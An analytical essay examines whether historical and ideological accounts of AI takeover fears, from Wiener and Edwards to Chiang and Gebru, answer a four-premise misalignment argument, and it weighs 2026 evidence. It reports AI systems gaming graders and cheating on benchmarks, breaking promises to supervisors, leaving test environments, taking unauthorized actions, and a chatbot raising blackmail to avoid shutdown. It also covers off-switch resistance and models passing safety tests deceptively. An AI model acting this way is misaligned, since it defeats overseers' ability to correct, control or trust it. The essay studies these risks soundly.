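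Good's career makes it harder to give a simple account of where the fear came from. When he gave the IBM lecture he worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, and in 1965 he thanked a typist at IDA, the institute that had advised the Pentagon on command and control. He was also more hopeful than Wiener. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He thought it reasonable to value the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom somebody had valued at £100 billion or more to the world, "although the sign is uncertain," meaning that it could be negative. Good wanted the machine and Wiener distrusted it, but both concluded that its aims might be the problem, though Good was a military scientist and Wiener a critic of the military.

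Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. His remark supports Edwards's view that fiction and technical work influenced each other. It also shows that a technical writer could take an idea from fiction and argue for it without relying on the story.

### Programs nobody understands

Other critics worried less about a machine with a bad goal than about people giving up their own judgment. Wiener came to share this concern. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness."

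Burck reported a similar warning from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler in *Science*. They thought a machine's neat, decisive answers would tempt people to skip moral judgments, and that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide. Burck found the warnings one-sided because a company that handed its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. That may be true of businesses, but it is less reassuring about nuclear forces, because there might be no survivors to learn from a mistake.

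The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave Burck a reason for the fear that conflicts with part of Edwards's account. Edwards connects stories of machine takeover with cyborg discourse, which treats minds and computers as the same kind of thing. Neisser feared computers in positions of authority because they were so different from people. A person concentrating on one task still has many other motives, whereas a computer pursues only its assigned problem. If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people.

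Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, saw the worry about judgment as a reason to limit what computers do. His best-known program, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist in conversation during the 1960s. According to the University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn't do*, he argued that people should not hand computers many kinds of decisions, including law cases, psychotherapy and the planning of battles, especially because large AI programs are "incomprehensible." The lecture gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move.

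A program can become incomprehensible even if it has no goal its makers would reject. Programmers add to it for years, the early ones leave, and eventually nobody knows how all the parts affect one another. The patches on Edwards's "leaky container" would have this effect too. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg 1980), an MIT master's thesis whose library record also lists Weizenbaum, argued that there is a strong relationship between a system being incomprehensible and people having to trust it. If officers cannot check a program's reasons, they can only accept its answer or ignore it.

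Wiener hoped that people would choose a machine's purposes carefully. Weizenbaum thought they should keep some decisions for themselves even if the machine performed well. Weizenbaum's view is closer to that of Edwards, who was more troubled by governments handing command to computers than by the instructions the computers received.

### Edwards on human extinction

Edwards later taught a first-year course called Preventing Human Extinction with Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who had the idea for it. They expected 40 students in 2019 and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*. The article lists four threats: nuclear war, infectious disease, climate change and "malevolent uses of artificial intelligence."

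That wording describes people who misuse AI, but the course also covered AI that acts against people. The spring 2020 syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby 2020), includes two lectures on AI, one on whether an AI can have goals and one on how little chance people would have to learn from experience with a superintelligence. Luby gave both. Edwards lectured on nuclear war, climate change and complex systems, and had students read every entry in a timeline of nuclear close calls. His part of the course was therefore closer to his own research, including the false alarms in *The Closed World*, than to Wiener's problem.

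Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the research on risks from advanced AI, gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to a 2023 article in *The Washington Post* that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The article also reports Edwards's doubts. Edwards, who called himself "an apocalypse guy," had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he considered "ultraserious." He found that some cared more about AI becoming as smart as people and destroying them.

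When the reporter asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards answered, "Not happening." He said there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He liked how readable AI safety forums were, but objected that the writing there bypassed expert review, in "a kind of alternate universe." He still thought climate change was a bigger threat. But ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety, and he noted that Stanford's computer science department was about to offer a regular class on alignment.

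None of this contradicts the thesis of *The Closed World*. A historian can think that the Cold War shaped stories of machine takeover, doubt that a takeover is near, and still want students to study the possibility. He can also take a grant to support such research without agreeing with the funder's estimate of the danger.

Edwards's answer about humans in the loop is a forecast, and his own history gives it mixed support. People caught the false missile warnings, but Igloo White had people in the loop too, and the guerrillas still fooled them. Wiener's war machine would also have had people around it, since somebody had to write the rules of the game and decide to trust the result.

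## Does calling takeover fears an ideology of control answer the misalignment argument?

Edwards doubted that machines would take over because he expected people to stay in the loop for decades. He has not argued that the fear of a takeover is only a symptom of the Cold War, though a reader might infer this from *The Closed World*'s account of how the Cold War taught Americans to imagine computers that watch and command everything. He also criticized scholars who thought they had refuted a scientific idea by showing its social origins. Other critics of AI do explain the fear by where it came from. Whether such explanations answer the fear depends on the argument that worried researchers make.

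### The argument in four premises

Misalignment is the condition of an AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend. The argument that it could lead to a takeover has four premises:

1. Companies are building AI systems that could become better than people at planning, research and persuasion, and they let these systems act in the world.
2. Developers do not write a system's goals into it. They train the system, and training can produce goals that nobody intended.
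3. A system can achieve almost any goal more fully if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal.
4. People have weak means of noticing an unintended goal and correcting it, and a failure with a very capable system might be permanent.

If all four premises are true, a capable system with an unintended goal would have a reason to take power from people, who might be unable to stop it. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

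*Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview, covers most of these steps. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the problem, says that engineers now grow AI systems rather than craft them. The programmers of Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, knew what their code did. Today's engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network, but not what the finished numbers do. Soares compares them to animal breeders who know all about pens and mating but little about DNA.

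The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more specific route to unintended goals when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) points out that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. The agents might therefore learn to pursue goals that were merely correlated with reward during training, and to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

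The third premise comes from Steve Omohundro, who proposed that systems pursuing almost any goal would develop "drives" to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. In his example, which Burden and colleagues retell, an AI system told to maximize paperclip production turns the whole earth into a factory and keeps its overseers from interfering. Limiting the task doesn't necessarily help. A system told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting them. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. On that view, a system would not give up its paperclip goal just because it became more intelligent.

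It is hard to design an off switch for a system that maximizes a score. Burden and colleagues summarize a proof of this by Soares and others, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a safe plan earns the system 60 points. If being switched off earns 0, the system will resist it, and if it earns 90, the system will misbehave until somebody switches it off. The designers might set the value at exactly 60, so that the system is indifferent. But suppose a reckless plan earns 100 points half the time and 0 the other half. It averages 50, so the system would normally reject it. If the system can provoke a shutdown whenever the plan goes badly, however, it gets either 100 or 60, an average of 80, so it will choose the reckless plan.

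Soares thinks the problem is harder still because engineers can safely learn from a failed test only while the system is too weak to escape. Eventually they have to rely on their method with a system that could escape. David Parnas made a similar objection to Reagan's missile shield, whose software would have had to work in its first real battle.

One weakness of the argument is that its third premise and the example of the off switch assume a system that consistently maximizes something. Burden and colleagues observe that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, don't obviously do that. A system with many loosely held aims might not pursue any of them strongly enough to resist being shut down. Another weakness is that the conclusion needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each can make it unlikely. Someone who gives each premise a 56 percent chance, assuming the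 earlier ones are true, should put the conclusion at about 10 percent, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.098.

Published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

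### What a debunking argument needs

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because what caused it had nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), breaks such arguments into a claim about what caused the belief and a claim that this cause does not track the truth. Applied to machine takeover, the ideological reading looks like this:

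1. People expect machines to take over because Cold War military culture taught them to see the world as something to control, and computers as minds that could control it.
2. Military culture would have taught them this whether or not advanced AI is dangerous.
3. So their expectation is unjustified.

Even if this works, it shows that the belief lacks support, not that it is false. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists established by other means that benzene has one.

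A belief's origin does matter when nothing else supports the belief. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that the belief came from the pill no longer has a reason to hold it, but can find one in a history book.

The ideological reading therefore works only if the military story is true of the people who hold the belief now, military culture produces the belief whether or not the danger is real, and these people have no other good reason for it. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the misalignment argument's four premises offer another reason. The premises could be wrong, but a critic has to say which one and why. A history of the military can't settle that, since none of the premises mentions the military.

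The causal story is also incomplete. Wiener, who warned about machines with the wrong purpose, refused to do military research after the war. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build advanced AI because he thought it could do enormous good. The institute turned only later to preventing the dangers. This history looks more like enthusiasts changing their minds than like a military habit of thought. A debunker could reply that Yudkowsky still grew up with the same films as everyone else.

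Debunking has more force against people who rely on experts, as most of us must. If Hinton's 10 percent estimate came from films, nobody else would have a reason to adopt it. The number of worried experts can also be misleading. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Their money helped people who shared the concern find jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A survey of people who work on AI safety would find a lot of worry partly because worried people are more likely to enter the field.

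### Why the films should not move a 10 percent estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will take power from people. Suppose also that Cold War culture had a 95 percent chance of producing films like *The Terminator* whether or not AI will take power. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI takes power in 100, and 95 of those have the films. AI does not take power in the other 900, and 855 of those have the films. AI therefore takes power in 95 of the 950 worlds with the films, which is still 10 percent.

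The films should not raise anyone's estimate of the danger, so learning about their military origins should lower it only for people who had counted the films as evidence. A filmgoer might start with odds of 1 to 18, a little over 5 percent, and double them to 1 to 9, or 10 percent, on the theory that such films are twice as likely if the danger is real. After learning that military culture would have produced the films whether or not the danger is real, the filmgoer should return to about 5 percent.

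Yudkowsky has done as much as anyone to spread the fear of advanced AI, but in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) he objected to this use of films. When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that a story is not a sample of possible futures, because an author made up everything in it. A film can distort a discussion even among people who don't believe it, because they start from its plot and then argue about how far reality will differ.

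His warning applies equally to people who dismiss the risk because it sounds like *The Terminator*. They too are basing their view of real machines on a film, and its director had no special knowledge of the future.

### Critics who look behind the fear

The clearest debunking argument traces takeover fears to business rather than the armed forces. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang opens *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because their own companies already grow as fast as they can and ignore the damage. When they imagine superintelligence, he argues, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism."

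Chiang thinks technologists' fears of AI are probably genuine but adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat." He rejects the idea that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from the distraction, was complacent about AI. In his view, the fears show that technologists can't think of moderation as a virtue.

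He also argues that a machine able to solve problems no person can solve should have what he calls insight, the ability of most adults to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would answer that the machine could ask the question but would judge the answer by its own goal. A machine with the goal of growing strawberries might conclude that a field was badly planned without seeing anything wrong with growing strawberries.

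Chiang's comparison with corporations also counts against him here. Corporations consist of people who have insight, and he says himself that capitalism does not reward them for using it. If an organization full of thoughtful people can harm everyone by pursuing one number, a machine with no other motive might do so too. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point in a reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

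Alexander's main objection is that anyone can explain any belief as a projection. By the same reasoning, he suggests, Einstein imagined black holes because he was a superstar who helped physics departments draw in money that should have gone to the humanities, but that wouldn't mean black holes aren't real. He also thinks Chiang got the history wrong, because Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley billionaires took an interest in it. Alexander's post shows that Chiang gave a bad reason for thinking AI isn't dangerous, but not that AI is dangerous. Some of Alexander's readers thought the post missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI as an illustration.

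Chiang later argued against the risk more directly in a *New Yorker* article. He examined the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves and found it less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. This is a reason to doubt that machines will surpass people quickly, but it weakens the four premises less, because a slowly improving system could also have the wrong goal, though people would have more time to notice.

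Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a harsher historical claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that their values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, developers use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability while they concentrate power and harm marginalized groups. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gebru and Torres among the researchers who contest the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

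Gebru and Torres's history concerns the people building AGI as much as those who fear it, and it would not show that the machines are safe. Their argument about testing is more relevant. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task against that task, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can properly test it for safety. That supports the fourth premise. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, while Soares wants governments to freeze most advanced AI research. They would not welcome the agreement, but neither side wants anyone to build AGI now.

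In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object that takeover fears help companies sell AI. They argue that the industry's boosters and its doomers both tell the public that AI is immensely powerful and bound to arrive, and that both distract from harms that are already happening, such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the term "artificial intelligence" has been marketing since McCarthy and his colleagues used it in their request to the Rockefeller Foundation. It lumps together programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and transcribe speech. Researchers who talk about thinking machines also benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

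Bender is right that a program that predicts protein shapes isn't a small version of Skynet. But the four premises concern agents trained to earn a score, and they don't depend on the word "AI" or the idea of a thinking machine. Anyone can ask whether those agents do things their developers tried to prevent.

Several critics have renewed the charge about language in 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes both the panic over rogue minds and the utopian hype as "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and policy. As an example of how politicians use them, Sinha cites Trump's speech to the United Nations that September, in which he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins." This race slogan fits Edwards's closed world well, but it has little to do with misalignment, because the winner might not be able to control the superintelligence.

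The essayist Audrey Watters comes closest to Edwards's own history in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), which uses David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers were never independent servants of progress, because they had to meet the criteria of those in power to work as engineers. Watters accuses doomers of exaggerating what AI can do and of telling a story in which only technology has agency.

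That is a fair complaint about anyone who calls a takeover inevitable, but Soares and Christiano both call for people to prevent one. The charge of exaggeration has also become harder to maintain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in the autumn of 2026.

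In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi claim that debates about AI have another origin, 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's novels and essays. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. Vinge did popularize the idea of a "singularity," but he drew heavily on Good's account of an intelligence explosion, which was decades older.

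These critics trace the fear to capitalism, eugenics, science fiction, or military and corporate power. Each story contains some truth, and a belief can have several sources. But the number of plausible origins supports Alexander's point that such stories are easy to construct. A critic who uses one of them against the belief should explain why that one is decisive.

### A reply that does address the premises

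Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue about what AI will do, not about why people fear it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to utopian and dystopian writers who treat AI as something like a separate species. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually.

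Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), setting out the aims of their new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what it can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics agree with many AI executives that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks, and these critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favor a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one and society's resilience is the most neglected.

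They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They think AI does much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against the first premise for present systems, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

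Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Soares mainly about how much a capable system could do before institutions responded. The bottlenecks that slow a hospital's use of AI don't necessarily slow an agent that is already connected to the hospital's computers. But hospitals have backups, and even an attacker with a brilliant plan needs money, equipment and people. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a misaligned system could do serious damage, but people would probably be able to recover. Soares accepts that people might recover from some early failures, but he thinks they could not recover once AI passed a certain level of ability.

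### Whom the fear serves

Knowing who benefits from a fear rarely settles whether it is true, and vice versa. Insurance companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Asking who benefits is still useful, because it can show why a government chose one remedy over another, or why a particular danger gets so much attention.

Well-funded groups now promote fear of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, has paid for 30 projects to produce online content, and its website mentions a budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ControlAI, a British group, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube. The video maker Drew Spartz made a video about Anthropic research in which a chatbot had raised the idea of blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The video failed at first. He then replaced "blackmail"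 in the title with "murder," based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Some people also benefit from dismissing fears of AI takeover. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump have attacked "doomers" for impeding progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. The charge of favoritism isn't absurd, since some of the AI safety movement's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. But the accusers would also benefit from weaker rules. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* announces an essay that makes a similar point about investors such as Marc Andreessen, who agree that AGI is possible but worry much more about regulation than about the technology.

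Some people have an interest in believing that AI is dangerous, and others in believing that it is safe. If having an interest in a belief refuted it, both beliefs would be refuted, but they can't both be false. A person's interests are a reason to check their evidence, and a statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, and he has said that AI developers, including OpenAI, should stop improving their training algorithms for now. He has spent his career on alignment, so he has a professional interest in people thinking it important, but following his advice would be costly for the company he helps oversee.

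### What the premises look like in 2026

The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

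The researchers therefore separated the two. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

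A version from earlier in training broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In another experiment, training an openly available model to cheat increased its shift toward whatever the grader preferred from 33 to 86 points.

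These are versions of one model without safety training, not the product customers used, and the strength of the trend varied among tasks. Breaking a promise in a coding exercise is also far from taking power. But the experiment shows that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend, which is the second premise. It also supports the fourth, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct. Some models sided with the users because they reasoned that the situation was a test and that graders would reward that choice.

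The security company Gray Swan measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. The reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA about how much less OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat than their rivals, gives 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

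The range weakens the claim that misbehavior is inevitable, since some developers have evidently done much better than others. But even at the low rates, the risk grows with repeated use. At 0.8 percent per run, an agent has about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. At 4.1 percent, the chance is over 98 percent. Cheating may also lead to more serious kinds of misbehavior, as Anthropic's researchers found in August with models that had learned to cheat in training, according to InternetUA.

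In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in July, more capable models did not cheat more, according to CyberScoop. The researchers blamed training and alignment methods instead. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they called it wrong less than half the time. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the damage can grow as people give agents more work and more access.

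There is less evidence on the third premise, that systems will seek power because it is useful. During the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left test environments or took unauthorized actions online, according to InternetUA and to Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. The list shows that such behavior happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents behaved well in the same period.

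Soares said that systems that seemed to try to escape in laboratories might be playing a role rather than acting strategically, and that it was hard to tell because engineers had grown the systems. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, some of it about machines that turn on their makers, so a model might act like a movie computer because it has learned how movie computers act. If so, the stories still would not be evidence of the danger, but they could contribute to it, a possibility the 10 percent example leaves out. Edwards argued that fictions help shape how people build and use machines, and this would be a more literal version of his claim.

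Christiano's warning of September 2026 combines evidence of this kind with a forecast. He expected AI research to be fully automated within several months to several years, and thought this could quickly lead to superintelligence. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. A steady 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years, so he expected the risk to be higher in the later years.

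According to Constantin, he told an interviewer ten weeks later that the risk for the coming year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Semafor describes him as a longtime believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, so his change of mind is stronger evidence to an outsider than another warning from a lifelong pessimist would be. The quick change also supports his caveat that the numbers are a personal judgment, not the output of a precise model.

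Evidence like this changes an estimate in a way that a history of the fear can't. Someone who had given each of the four premises 56 percent might now raise the second to 90 percent. The combined estimate would then rise from about 10 to about 16 percent, whether the person had first heard of the danger from Wiener, a film or the Pentagon.

### Promises of control

Edwards's history remains useful for judging the proposed remedies. He showed how often officials paid for systems that were supposed to provide complete oversight, and how often those systems had gaps. Some AI safety plans are meant to provide similar oversight.

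If governments halted the development of superintelligence, as MIRI wants, they would have to detect every project that broke the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting each of 20 secret projects. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one project is enough for a catastrophe, the inspectors have the same problem SAGE's designers had with nuclear bombers, which is that missing even one could be catastrophic. If a halt mainly buys time, catching 19 out of 20 could still be very valuable. The plan could also require a great deal of surveillance, and its supporters should say who would carry it out and who would oversee them.

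Safety tests can give a false picture of control, as Igloo White's truck counts did. A company that trains a model until it passes certain tests, then cites those tests as proof of safety, is likewise checking its work with the signals that guided it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model aiming to please its graders could score highly on alignment tests and still behave badly when nobody is grading it. An independent check has to look for something the model did not learn to show.

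Soares says people assured him about ten years ago that advanced AI would be kept in what amounts to a closed world, with no internet connection and with highly trained gatekeepers examining everything it produced. Instead, companies put their systems online as soon as they could, and nobody hired any gatekeepers.

Perfect control would raise a different worry. An opinion article in *The Los Angeles Times*, discussed in a forum post called *The real AI nightmare*, argues that people should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want, because "The real danger is us." Edwards would recognize the concern, since in his account the closed world was always meant to be controlled by someone. A commenter on the post objected that the phrase "the real" danger implies there is only one. The commenter pointed out that guaranteeing an AI system will treat animals kindly requires being able to guarantee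 something about its behavior in the first place.

Edwards's suspicion of control therefore strengthens the misalignment argument in one respect. If systems meant to provide total control usually fall short, then a plan to keep a superintelligent system permanently under control probably will too, which is close to the fourth premise. Kapoor and colleagues recommend resilience, which does not depend on total control because it assumes that some defenses will fail and prepares people to recover. Resilience works when people can still recover, but Soares fears a failure that would leave them unable to.
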